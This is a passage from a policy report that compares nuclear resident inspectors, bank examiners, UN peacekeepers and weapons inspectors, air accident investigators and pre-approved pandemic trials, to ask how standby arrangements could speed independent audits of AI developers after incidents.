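The NRC divided the work so that not every inspector needed the same experience. The senior resident at each site was responsible for the whole inspection and usually came from a regional office. The junior residents were mostly new hires who had worked for a utility or in the Navy. They did narrower tasks, such as checking that valves and switches were in the right position or watching the operator carry out a safety test. They needed up to 12 months of training, some of it after they arrived, while most new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months to prepare for a senior post. The NRC's training group went from seven instructors to 14 in the second half of 1979 and more than doubled its time on reactor simulators.

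GAO worried that the NRC was going too fast. Under the original plan, each resident would have had at least 18 months of experience at the NRC, and GAO thought it would be a mistake to send underqualified people instead. It also found the training too general. For example, everyone bound for a pressurised water reactor trained on a Westinghouse simulator, even if their plant's reactor came from another manufacturer. GAO suggested that residents attend the utilities' own courses for new employees. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could likewise attend its courses for new employees, since they have to learn internal tools that outsiders have never used.

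The division of labour probably made the fast expansion possible, but it did not produce enough senior people. Greher and colleagues report that recruiting residents from the regional offices had in some cases left those offices with no experienced generalists, and that the NRC worried about its regional inspections and its ability to respond to incidents. The offices also needed more supervisors for the residents, and the best candidates were often the people who had just left to become residents.

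The NRC was also short of people to check the quality of its inspections, just as it was hiring many inexperienced inspectors. The team that did this work had ten members at the end of September 1979 instead of the approved 15, partly because of transfers and promotions connected with the new programme.

### Rules against getting too close

Congress feared that residents would lose their objectivity if they saw the same plant staff every day. To prevent this, the NRC limited residents to three to five years at one site and did not send anyone to a plant whose owner had recently employed them. Residents could not share cars with plant employees or attend the company's social events. GAO adds that their families could not regularly socialise with plant employees either, even where few other people in town had similar interests.

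Greher and colleagues thought the best protection might be a second inspector at the same site, because residents could then talk to a colleague instead of depending on plant staff for company. Supervisors phoned residents almost every working day and listened for phrases such as "my licensee", which might suggest that an inspector had started to identify with the operator.

There is little evidence that these rules worked. After about 18 months, supervisors had seen no clear loss of objectivity, but the team that might have tested for it directly had not yet tried. Some NRC staff were suspicious because they thought residents reported fewer violations than regional inspectors did. But residents may have fewer violations to report if they get operators to fix problems early.

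Rotation also increases the number of people an inspectorate needs. If a senior resident leaves after three years and a replacement takes two years to train, the NRC has to start training the replacement after the first year and pay both people for the next two.

The NRC's experience suggests that new posts can be created much faster than inspectors can gain experience, so a rapid expansion of embedded teams at AI companies would probably start by taking people from METR's reviews and incident investigations. It would help to give new evaluators well-defined tasks, as the NRC does with junior inspectors. They could check, for example, that logs are complete or that a developer has run the tests it promised.

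The rotation rules would be harder to copy. The NRC's 1980 plan covered 63 operating sites, so an inspector who finished at one could move to another. An embedded evaluator who leaves Anthropic could move to only a few other developers, and would arrive knowing a direct competitor's secrets. A limit of three to five years might push experienced evaluators out of the field or into a job with one of the developers.

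### Bank examiners

UA.News reports that Anthropic compared METR's top-tier access to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable as far as daily work goes, because both kinds of examiner stay for a long time, see confidential records, and can ask questions as they come up instead of waiting for an annual visit.

METR's team is smaller than the banks' teams of examiners, though, and the examiners also have rotating staff and decades of established procedure, as Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag. Anthropic fares better in a comparison with nuclear plants. METR's six people outnumber the residents the NRC planned for any single plant in 1980 except Three Mile Island, which was to have seven. But specialists from the NRC's regional offices also supported the residents, visiting regularly to inspect things like welding and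 radiation protection. METR has few other technical staff, and they also have other companies to assess.

The bigger difference is legal power. Federal law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose different examiners or end the arrangement because it dislikes their conclusions. METR has only the access Anthropic has agreed to give it, and can't make anyone answer questions. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. But it has to rely mostly on public pressure, whereas examiners can rely on the regulator to act on a private report.

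Banking also offers a recent example of why it helps to have examiners already in place, since they can at least keep asking questions when a formal review is late. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that US regulators paused some cybersecurity examinations of banks in May 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview. People familiar with the matter said that examiners were still working with the banks on cybersecurity and that the delay did not mean less oversight. Oversight may still have weakened, since these discussions are not a substitute for a formal examination.

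METR could do the same at Anthropic while waiting for data or for the terms of a new investigation, but only if Anthropic continues to let it in. A bank examiner can count on access during a dispute with the bank, which is when an outside examiner is likely to need it most.

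## Standby peacekeepers and trained weapons inspectors

Bank examiners already work inside the bank when a dispute begins, but the United Nations (UN) can't station peacekeepers in every country that might need them, so it has tried to have people ready to travel. In the 1990s it kept a long list of troops that governments said they might provide, but the governments on the list sent none when the UN tried to reinforce its mission in Rwanda in May 1994. The weapons inspectors who went to Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2013 had trained beforehand, and both groups started within three weeks.

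### A list of promises

The UN has no army, so it has to ask governments for troops each time the Security Council approves a mission. Under the Standby Arrangements System, governments told the UN in advance which units they might send, how soon and on what conditions. The soldiers stayed and trained at home. *Military Component of United Nations Peace-keeping Operations* (Abraszewski, Hennes and colleagues, 1995) reports that Jordan and Denmark had signed memoranda on these terms by May 1995. Another 39 countries had said they were willing to take part, and the offers totalled about 72,000 people.

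The list roughly doubled over the next five years. By 2000 it held 147,900 people from 87 countries, on 7 to 90 days' notice. These figures come from the Brahimi report (2000), a review of peace operations written for the United Nations. Only 31 of the 87 countries had signed memoranda, and even these confirmed that a government could "just say no" to any request. When the UN asked for whole military units, governments refused far more often than they agreed.

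Despite its name, the UN's standby system was closer to a collection of pledges than to a standby arrangement. The September 2026 pledges to give AI evaluators access similarly left the terms open. Laegreid, who has written on peacekeeping in Rwanda, says the UN system did give officials a clearer picture of the troops and equipment that might be available, but no guarantee of getting them.

Governments understandably kept the right to refuse, because a firm promise would have committed their soldiers to a future war in an unknown country. After the killings of peacekeepers in Mogadishu and Kigali, they had trouble persuading their parliaments to take that risk. An AI evaluator who agrees to be on call risks a disrupted month, so a firm promise should be easier to get from evaluators than from armies.

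### Rwanda, May to August 1994

The UN already had a small force in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. After the murder of ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its battalion, and on 21 April the Security Council cut the force to about 270. On 17 May, with the killing still going on, the Council authorised 5,500 troops. According to a United Nations (1996) history of the mission, the plan was to have one full battalion in place within a week, two more within two weeks and the whole force within a month.

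Abraszewski and colleagues note that 19 governments had troops on standby at the time and that none agreed to contribute. On 19 May, two days after the vote, UN officials met possible contributors but got no firm commitments, according to Reuters' *Deux responsables de l'ONU partent pour Kigali* (1994).

A month later the UN had approached more than 50 countries. The United Nations' *Letter dated 19 June 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994) lists the resulting offers. Nine African countries had offered infantry, but only Ethiopia's battalion was fully equipped, and the other eight countries needed someone else to supply the equipment. Richer countries had equipment but offered no infantry for the UN force. The United States offered 50 armoured vehicles and Britain 50 trucks. Italy and the Netherlands each offered one aircraft, on condition that it stay out of Rwandan airspace.

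The UN therefore had to match soldiers from one country with vehicles from another. At the end of May, Ghana was ready to send troops immediately, but they had to wait for armoured vehicles. Troops given unfamiliar equipment also had to learn to use it before deploying. The first phase should have taken a week. By mid-June, the UN expected to finish it in early July at best, about seven weeks after the vote.

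On 18 June, when all 5,500 troops should have been in place, the mission had 503 people, of whom 354 were troops. Four days later, Brazil's delegate pointed out that the Security Council was about to vote on its fifth Rwanda resolution in some 60 days and the expanded force had still not deployed (UN Security Council, 1994). On 25 July the mission still had fewer than 500 troops. By then the rebels had won the civil war and, by the UN's estimate at the time, as many as 500,000 people had died.

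The mission took over south-western Rwanda from a French-led force on 21 August, 96 days after the Council authorised the expansion. The Secretary-General had written in June that the mission might need about three more months before it could do its full job. That would have made about four months in all, compared with the one month planned.

### Attempts to repair the system

The first fix came in December 1995, when the Security Council backed partnerships between countries whose troops lacked equipment and governments that could provide it, according to a United Nations (1995) press release. If the partners settled the details in advance, they could avoid the haggling that had held up the Ghanaians. But either partner could still back out, leaving the troops no better equipped than before.

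The Netherlands went much further, proposing that the UN recruit its own brigade of professional soldiers, available at all times, at an estimated cost of $250 million to $300 million a year. Because the soldiers would have worked for the UN, governments could not have refused to send them. Other countries raised questions about money, command and where to base the brigade, and the UN never created it.

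Denmark's more modest idea became the Standby High-Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). A group of countries would train units to common standards and keep a permanent planning staff, so that officers would know one another before a mission began. The brigade became available in 2000 and sent a force to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea later that year. Planning together can make a force work better once it arrives, but SHIRBRIG's members still decided case by case whether to take part. After that mission, the brigade mostly supplied planners and headquarters staff, and its members closed it in 2009.

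The Brahimi panel argued that the first six to 12 weeks after a ceasefire are often the most critical. It proposed that the UN commit to being able to fully deploy a traditional mission within 30 days of a Security Council resolution, and a complex one within 90 days. In November 2000 the Council asked everyone concerned to work towards the 30-day target, according to a United Nations (2000) press release.

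The panel saw three ways to meet the targets, and the UN could combine them: permanent reserves of people, equipment and money; extremely reliable standby forces; or enough warning to prepare before the Council voted. It noted that many governments had opposed all three. They didn't want a UN army, wouldn't make firm standby promises, objected to the cost of stockpiling equipment, and discouraged planning for missions that the Council had not yet approved. A deadline alone does little when governments oppose the means of meeting it, and Illinois may find the same with its audits.

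Some of the panel's smaller proposals are more useful as models. The panel suggested that the Security Council leave a resolution for a large mission in draft until governments had firmly committed the troops, so that the Council could not promise a force that didn't exist. It also wanted the UN to inspect each contingent before departure, because some soldiers had arrived without rifles and others with rifles but no helmets.

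The panel's proposed on-call list of about 100 military officers was the closest to a standby arrangement. Governments would nominate officers, and the UN would vet them. The officers would take a week of classes, spend about ten weeks with an existing mission, and then return to their normal jobs. For up to two years, they would have to be ready to leave within seven days. The UN would pay nothing while they waited, because their own armies would still employ them. This arrangement only works if the employer can spare its people at short notice, which would be much harder for a small evaluator like METR than for an army.

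The UN was short of civilians too. In missions six to 12 months old, about half of the specialist posts were vacant. The UN had no list of vetted candidates, so officials phoned governments and other agencies to ask for people who could leave almost overnight. They hired at least 1,500 people this way in a year, but the panel thought quality had suffered. Training suffered as well, because the people best able to teach were too busy running missions.

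In 2015 the UN replaced the old list with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, which ranks offers by how much preparation has gone into them. At Level 1 a government has made a pledge. A unit reaches Level 2 after UN staff have assessed it, and Level 3 after the UN and the government have worked through the details of its equipment and transport. At the Rapid Deployment Level, the government also promises to deploy the unit within 60 days of a request, though it can still refuse the request.

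This is a clear improvement on a list that counted a vague promise the same as a trained battalion. It also allows several steps to be done before the trigger, including the inspection and much of the negotiation. But even if the request goes out on the day of the vote, 60 days is twice the Brahimi target of 30 days for a traditional mission.

It is also hard to show that the readiness levels themselves save time. Governments that accept inspections and settle the paperwork are probably the ones most eager to send troops, and they would deploy faster anyway. A better test would compare how quickly the same country deployed to missions of similar size and danger before and after its units moved up a level.

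### Inspectors who trained before they had access

The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to check whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, but Iraq didn't let it in for nearly three years. UNMOVIC used that time to hire a core staff in New York, study the records of its predecessor, UNSCOM, and choose sites to visit. It also ran training courses for outside experts, who then returned to their own jobs and stayed on a roster.

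The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, giving the inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site. They could interview people without Iraqi officials in the room, a right that evaluators at AI companies have often lacked. The resolution allowed 45 days for inspections to resume, but the first took place 19 days later, on 27 November.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had even less to arrange. It employs inspectors permanently because the treaty it enforces requires regular inspections of chemical plants and weapons stockpiles. On 27 September 2013 its Executive Council decided that inspections in Syria should begin by 1 October, and the Security Council endorsed the plan the same day. The first team reached Damascus on 1 October. The United States and Russia had agreed on the outline of the plan on 14 September, so the OPCW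 also had about two weeks' warning.

| Operation | Decision | First milestone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN observers on the Uganda–Rwanda border | 22 June 1993 | Advance party arrives, 18 August | 57 |
| Original UN mission in Rwanda | 5 October 1993 | Advance party arrives, 27 October | 22 |
| Expanded UN mission in Rwanda | 17 May 1994 | Takes over the south-west, 21 August | 96 |
| French-led force in Rwanda | 22 June 1994 | Operation begins, 23 June | 1 |
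| UNMOVIC in Iraq | 8 November 2002 | First inspections, 27 November | 19 |
| OPCW in Syria | 27 September 2013 | Team reaches Damascus, 1 October | 4 |

The milestones are not equivalent, because an advance party is a small part of a mission (21 people in Rwanda in 1993), while taking over a region requires a large force. The first inspection teams in Iraq and Syria were also small, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast the UN could have moved 5,500 soldiers. But the inspectors are the closer comparison for AI audits, which also need only a few people.

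Inspections that started quickly did not necessarily finish quickly. Syria met the deadline of 1 November 2013 for making its declared production equipment unusable, but the last of its declared chemicals did not leave the country until June 2014. They had to be taken through a civil war to the coast and loaded onto ships, which the inspectors couldn't do themselves. UNMOVIC had to leave Iraq with its work unfinished in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

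### What the inspectors had that the troops lacked

| | Troops for Rwanda, 1994 | UNMOVIC, 2002 | OPCW, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Each government could decline | Core staff were UN employees; experts on the roster could decline | Inspectors were employees |
| Training | Some still needed training on borrowed equipment | Courses before access | Already working as inspectors |
| Equipment | Often had to come from another country | Mostly UNMOVIC's own | The OPCW's own, with help from the UN and governments |
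| Funding | Budget depended on approval of the mission | A share of Iraq's oil revenue, available while it waited | Regular budget for staff, extra contributions for Syria |
| Legal access | UN mandate and assurances from both sides | Resolution 1441 | Treaty, OPCW decision and UN resolution |

Standby arrangements need funding between deployments, when that need is easy to overlook. UNMOVIC could pay staff and run courses for years without inspecting anything. By contrast, the Brahimi panel found that the Secretary-General mostly lacked the authority to hire people or buy equipment for a mission before the Security Council had approved it, however likely approval seemed. An evaluator that earns money only from completed audits couldn't afford to keep staff on standby for an incident.

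Waiting for legal access can delay a team that is otherwise ready. The observers on the Ugandan side of the border needed an agreement with Uganda, which entered into force on 16 August 1993. Their advance party arrived two days later, so the agreement was probably what had delayed them. The Hugging Face investigators likewise started on the day they agreed terms with OpenAI.

Either the governments or organizations supplying personnel or the host can block a deployment. In Rwanda, the main problem was that governments would not send people. UNMOVIC had people, but Iraq kept them out until November 2002. A roster of AI evaluators would solve only the first problem. If a developer could still refuse them after an incident, they would be trained but unable to inspect, as UNMOVIC's experts were in 2001.

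### Was it just political will?

This preparation may have mattered much less than whether powerful governments wanted a deployment to happen. They wanted inspectors in Iraq and Syria, but most did not want to risk their soldiers in Rwanda. The Secretary-General took this view in August 1994, writing that the resources to help Rwanda existed but the political will to provide them was missing.

The French-led operation is good evidence for this. France offered to lead a force, the Security Council approved it on 22 June, and the operation started the next day. Several other governments also had trained and well-equipped troops and could presumably have moved much faster if they had wanted to.

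But Ghana was willing to send troops and still couldn't get them to Rwanda, because it lacked armoured vehicles. France deployed quickly because it was willing, had an army ready and had planned before the vote. Later assessments also gave more than one cause. Ingvar Carlsson, who chaired an independent inquiry into the UN's actions, blamed a lack of both resources and commitment, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999). The inquiry's report (United Nations, 1999) covers the lack of political will and the UN's organisational problems under separate headings.

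Iraq offers a better comparison because the Security Council sent inspectors there twice, both times under strong American pressure. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it created UNSCOM from scratch, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the first inspections, with UNSCOM's help, about six weeks later. In 2002, UNMOVIC had a trained roster and began inspections in less than three weeks. Training can't account for the whole difference, because UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's files and Iraq had already agreed to let inspectors return. Political will can't easily account for it either, since it was strong both times.

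Political will seems to determine whether anyone is sent at all, and preparation how soon they can start after the decision to send them. Preparation also takes some political will, because it costs money and limits a government's freedom. The governments that rejected all three of the Brahimi panel's options knew that they were keeping their freedom to stay out of the next war.

AI developers have a similar choice. After an incident, a company may have strong reasons to delay outside auditors or limit what they can see. It is likely to agree to broader access before an incident, when it doesn't know what auditors will find, so that is the better time to ask it to give up the right to refuse.

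The French operation also shows a danger of relying on whoever can arrive first. France had earlier supported Rwanda's government against the rebels, who strongly opposed the return of French troops. The evaluator that can reach an AI company fastest will often already work closely with it, so others may have reason to doubt its independence.

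## Air accident teams and pre-approved epidemic trials

The weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria had both trained people and a legal right of access, so their speed doesn't show how much each contributed. American air accident investigators also have both. British medical research comes closer to testing them separately, because in early 2020 some researchers had trial plans that were already approved, while others had experienced staff and a network of hospitals but no plan. One group without a plan wrote one and enrolled its first patient within ten days.

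### The duty roster

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, keeps a "go team" on call. Specialists from across the agency take turns on duty, when they must be reachable 24 hours a day. A senior investigator leads the team, and each of the others covers one subject, such as the engines, the weather or the crew's fatigue and training. They keep their tools and safety boots ready, but most don't pack a suitcase in advance because they could be sent to the heat of Florida or the cold of Alaska.

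The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the team set off within two hours, but deliberately no sooner, to leave room for the emergency crews. The NTSB now says only "as quickly as possible". After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington on the evening of 29 January 2025, the agency announced just after midnight that it had launched a team, which would arrive overnight (VPM, *The National Transportation Safety Board has launched an investigation*, 2025). This was an easy case because the NTSB has its headquarters in Washington.

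A duty roster would be much less useful if investigators had to negotiate access when they arrived. The NTSB refers participants to the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 for its powers. Federal law lets investigators enter the accident site, examine the wreckage and the operator's records, and subpoena witnesses and documents. An airline can't choose the questions or which weeks of its records investigators may see, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

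### Company experts under the Board's control

The NTSB can't employ an expert on every engine and aircraft, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to supply specialists. Under this "party system", the specialists work in groups led by NTSB investigators. In an air accident, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

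The NTSB can organize the parties and groups quickly because it settled the terms long before the crash. Once the go team has arrived, the agency holds a meeting to name the parties and define the groups, then holds a progress meeting every evening (NTSB, 2024). The parties sign a standard NTSB form, which includes a promise not to claim in a later lawsuit that information they received through the investigation is privileged. Only the NTSB may release information about the investigation, and a party that releases any without permission risks exclusion, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources*.

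The investigators at OpenAI also needed the company's engineers, who knew where the data was. The party system would have let the investigators use that knowledge without giving OpenAI control over what they published.

Borrowed experts have interests of their own. An engine manufacturer would rather blame the pilot than its engine, and the pilots' union would prefer the opposite. Including both can help, because each has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. In an AI incident, the developer might be the only party with relevant expertise, unless investigators also brought in the victim, as they could have done with Hugging Face.

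The NTSB also relies on the parties because it is small. *Fly By*, an Arnolt Center news article that questions the agency's independence because of this reliance, reports that it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, or at least 12 events per investigator. The article also reports that the budget had stayed relatively flat since the late 1990s, and that officials said they prioritize accidents likely to lead to industry-wide safety recommendations. These figures don't come from an official audit, but the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a similar number of events and acknowledges that the party system helps the agency cover them.

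### Months of analysis after a quick start

Air accident investigators stay at the scene for a few days to several weeks, so the six days on site at OpenAI were not unusually short. But air accident investigators then continue their work elsewhere. Engine specialists might take an engine apart at the manufacturer, and those who study the crew might visit the airline's training base. The analysis takes place at headquarters.

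The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about 30 days after an accident and a final report after 12 to 24 months. The preliminary report on the Washington collision took about six weeks and the final one about a year. The final report made 50 safety recommendations and blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*

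A team that leaves within hours therefore saves perhaps a few days in an investigation that lasts a year or more. Those days matter because crews have to clear the wreckage and witnesses start to forget. Publishing two reports also lets the NTSB release basic facts early without guessing at the cause. Anthropic might have avoided its mistaken first explanation of its July 2026 incidents if it had reported the facts separately from the cause.

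### Studies that wait for an outbreak

Researchers face a similar problem in epidemics, because there may be no patients left by the time a study is ready. Before testing a drug, they have to write a protocol (a detailed study plan), find money, get approval from an ethics committee and the medicines regulator, and sign contracts with hospitals.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, a French trial of corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, started two to three weeks after the peak. It recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed, according to Lim, Meakin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation*. *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics* reports that the trial's researchers later concluded they could have started a month earlier, before the peak. This would have required seeking approvals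 at the same time instead of one after another, and having local pharmacists prepare the drugs.

*The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) reports that some British studies also finished too late to have much immediate effect on care, even though funders had hurried. But a study funded in 2008, before the pandemic, came out within weeks of the first British cases.

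In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, therefore paid for a set of "hibernating" studies. The researchers would get approvals, arrange data, test their methods where necessary, and then wait. The nine studies covered subjects such as public behaviour, vaccines, pregnancy and decisions about hospital admission.

Only one of them, ASAP, was a randomised drug trial. It would test whether low doses of a corticosteroid helped adults in hospital with pandemic influenza. According to *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013), the NIHR had called for proposals in 2011, and the researchers aimed to have everything in place by the end of 2013. At one hospital, in Derby, the approvals came through in July 2014. The trial was supposed to start within 28 days, but preparing it had taken about three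 years.

### The missing pharmacist

In September 2015 the ASAP team tested that target with a rehearsal at the Derby hospital. A junior doctor who knew nothing about the trial played the patient, and bottles of sterile water replaced the drug.

The supplier delivered the bottles to the manufacturing unit within three days. They stayed there because the only person qualified to release them was away and had no deputy. When this person returned, they also questioned whether the amber bottles would protect the drug from light, and someone had to resolve that with the manufacturer. The bottles reached the hospital on day 28.

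The simulated patient arrived on day 30, as planned, and staff dispensed the treatment 23 minutes after hearing of the arrival. Lim and colleagues count the exercise as a success, but a real patient could hardly have joined the trial before day 28.

The rehearsal found other problems that a review of the paperwork had missed. The hospital pharmacy's stock system required staff to unpack each carton, which could have disturbed the random order in which patients were to receive the drug or the placebo. Some contact details were wrong, some documents were out of date, and the agreements set no deadline for delivering the drug. The exercise cost £1,995, which seems a good price for finding these problems before a pandemic.

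### What happened in 2020

| Study | Approved in advance? | Start | First patient | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP rehearsal | Yes | Activated 15 September 2015 | 15 October 2015 (a volunteer) | 30 |
| ISARIC study in the UK | Yes | Activated 17 January 2020 | 6 February 2020 | 20 |
| RECOVERY | No | Drafting began 9 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 10 |

ISARIC, an international network for research on dangerous infections, had written a protocol with the World Health Organization (WHO) for collecting standard data and samples from patients in any new outbreak. The British version was one of the nine hibernating studies. It had WHO ethics approval from April 2013, according to *Viral Coinfections in Hospitalized Coronavirus Disease 2019 Patients*.

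The 20 days overstate how long the British study needed, because there was almost nobody to enrol. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) dates the first confirmed British case to 31 January, two weeks after activation. The first patient joined six days later.

By 19 April the study had enrolled 20,133 people in 208 hospitals, about a third of all patients admitted with covid-19 in England, Scotland and Wales. This took 2,468 research nurses, administrators and medical students. Approvals let the study start on time, but staffing limited how many patients it could include. Docherty and colleagues acknowledge that staff shortages reduced enrolment and left gaps in the data.

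The study was also easier to run than a drug trial. It observed patients without treating them, and in England and Wales it didn't need their consent to use anonymised data from routine records.

The RECOVERY trial, which tested several treatments at once, had no pre-approved plan. Oxford researchers began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). Within two months the trial had more than 10,000 patients in 176 hospitals. On 16 June, 99 days after drafting began, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap corticosteroid, saved lives.

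### Why RECOVERY was so fast

The researchers had to write a new plan, but they could use existing organisations to carry it out. Oxford Population Health says two of its trials units shared the work, one leading on the computer systems and the other on collecting routine health data. An NIHR network already linked investigators and nurses in hospitals around the country. Three developers built the main computer systems in 72 hours, a job that normally takes months.

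They also kept the trial simple. It had one main outcome, whether the patient died within 28 days, and staff needed about five minutes to enter a patient, not counting consent. The drugs were already in use for other diseases, so doctors knew their side effects. RECOVERY compared each drug with normal care and used no placebo, so nobody had to make and check matching bottles, the step that delayed the ASAP rehearsal.

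The approvals came quickly because the government's chief medical officers declared the trial a national priority, and ethics committees and regulators reviewed it at once instead of putting it in the queue. Ed Juszczak, who worked on RECOVERY and so was not a neutral judge, insisted that the reviews were still robust. Some of the oversight continued after the trial started. An independent committee first met on 31 March, when 151 patients had joined, and then checked the results every two weeks. The medicines regulator also asked more than once for recruitment to stop or for confidential results, and the committee resolved these requests without revealing the main results.

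Like RECOVERY, the intensive care trial REMAP-CAP benefited. It received urgent public health status on 31 March, which brought faster reviews of changes to its protocol, according to a witness statement published by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025).

Juszczak said the staff had kept up this pace by dropping all their other projects and working around the clock, which "isn't sustainable long-term". A small team can work this way for one emergency but probably not for several in a year.

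### How much time the approvals saved

RECOVERY enrolled its first patient six days after submitting its protocol, so prior approval would have saved at most six days. A finished protocol might also have saved the four days spent drafting. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* notes that British approvals normally took months and sometimes years, so prior approval would have saved far more time in an ordinary queue. The French researchers' estimated saving of a month falls in between, though it also depended on preparing the drugs differently.

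ASAP, the pre-approved trial, was due to start when the WHO declared a pandemic, which it did on 11 March 2020. If ASAP had met its 28-day target exactly, its first patient would have joined on 8 April, 20 days after RECOVERY's. That delay would have had more to do with placebos and bottles than with approvals.

Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio*, describe RECOVERY's dexamethasone arm as "effectively an adaptation" of ASAP. The years of preparation therefore contributed to the trial's most important result, even though RECOVERY needed new approvals. It is unclear how many days of drafting this saved.

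People and networks mattered more than paperwork in Britain in March 2020, but only because everyone who had to give permission was in a hurry to give it. An AI company under investigation may not be in a hurry, and an agreement made beforehand could then save weeks.

### What went out of date

Eight of the nine hibernating studies became active in 2020. The telephone survey of public behaviour started first and needed no substantial changes, and the pregnancy study only had to switch from influenza to covid-19. The study of emergency departments needed a fast review of its amended protocol. When Simpson, Thomas and colleagues wrote, a project on vaccines and antiviral drugs was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions because its researchers wanted to add new kinds of data.

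The ninth study could not start. It relied on an annual health survey whose staff visited people at home, and social distancing stopped the visits. The study's researchers had recognised this dependence years earlier but had no substitute ready.

The studies had needed constant maintenance while they waited. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) reports that ASAP needed annual checks on whether the hospitals were still ready and interested, as well as contract reviews and replacements for expiring drugs. Family doctors gradually abandoned the records system that one study used, so its researchers had to add a second. Another study had designed paper forms for emergency departments that were moving to electronic records. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close the dormant studies because they had no category for research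 that was approved but not recruiting.

These problems built up over about seven years. A plan for investigating an AI company would probably go out of date faster, because developers replace their models and internal tools within months. The plan would need checking more than once a year, ideally with a rehearsal in which the developer has to hand over a real set of transcripts.

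## What a standby arrangement for AI auditors would shorten

The pre-approved drug trial had its plan, money and permissions in place, but getting bottles to a hospital still took four weeks in its rehearsal. Because preparation saves time only on the steps it covers, the table shows which of four things each case had settled in advance: people who could start, a right of access, money, and terms for publication. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

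| Case | Settled beforehand | Deployment lag | Reporting lag | Longest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report | People, money | Unknown | 8 days | METR's first draft |
| Frontier Risk Report | Money | About 3–7 weeks | About 7–11 weeks | Redaction, further analysis and writing |
| Embedded exercise at OpenAI | Unclear | Unknown | 72 days | Wait for publication |
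| Hugging Face investigation | Money for staff | 9 days with partial data, 26 with nearly complete data | 10 days | Collecting transcripts |
| Investigation of Anthropic's incidents | Money for staff | About 41 days to signed terms | Nothing published by early December | The investigation or its publication |
| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Money for staff | At most 33 days | – | Talks about publication |
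| OpenAI's four agreements | Nothing binding | At least 65 days | – | Negotiation |
| UK institute's inquiry into its own tests | People, access, money | Same day | Unknown; first report 7 days after the alert | Explaining the cause |
| EU medical device certifiers | Nothing under the new rules | 842 days on average for approval | – | Approval |
| US resident nuclear inspectors | Access | 42 months to fill most posts, then almost none | – | Funding, hiring and training |
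| UN troops for Rwanda, 1994 | A list of non-binding offers | 96 days | – | Finding troops and equipment |
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 2002 | People, money | 19 days | – | Nearly three years' wait for access |
| Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria | People, access, money | 4 days | – | Removing the chemicals |
| US air accident investigators | All four | Hours | Unknown; final report after 12–24 months | Analysis |
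| ASAP drug trial rehearsal | Plan, approvals, money | 30 days | – | Releasing the trial bottles |
| RECOVERY drug trial | People and hospital network | 10 days | – | Enrolling and following patients |

The air accident investigators, the inspectors in Syria and the UK institute had people, access and money in place, and all started within four days. Resident nuclear inspectors could respond just as fast once they had moved in. Every other start in the table took at least nine days. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fast starters sent small teams and the UK institute was investigating itself. But lacking just one of the three was enough to delay an otherwise prepared team, as when Iraq kept trained inspectors out.

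A standby arrangement needs separate terms for publication. Among the AI cases with exact dates, the longest reporting lag was 72 days, and it followed an exercise in which the evaluators had deep access. A contract that only gave evaluators access sooner would not have shortened that lag.

### Existing proposals

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted online for criticism, covers part of what such a contract would need. In the first six hours, the developer would secure its logs, record which model versions were involved and keep a full record of prompts and outputs. An independent evaluator would get secure access within the first day or so. Experts would then diagnose the problem while officials decided how to respond, and by the third day the public would learn who was conducting the review. The proposal calls for reporting thresholds, secure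 channels and standards of evidence to be in place before an incident. It does not name a team, specify who pays, set a deadline for redactions or include a penalty for refusal.

Its timetable is better suited to preserving evidence than to reaching conclusions. After two days at OpenAI, the outside investigators still could not draw confident conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews triggered by serious incidents, along with standard terms of engagement. They want standard terms mainly to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, but such terms would also leave less to negotiate. METR's July 2026 proposal sets out the questions and the kinds of access an investigation needs. The contract below combines these ideas with lessons from the older cases, and its time limits are illustrative.

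### Trigger, people and start time

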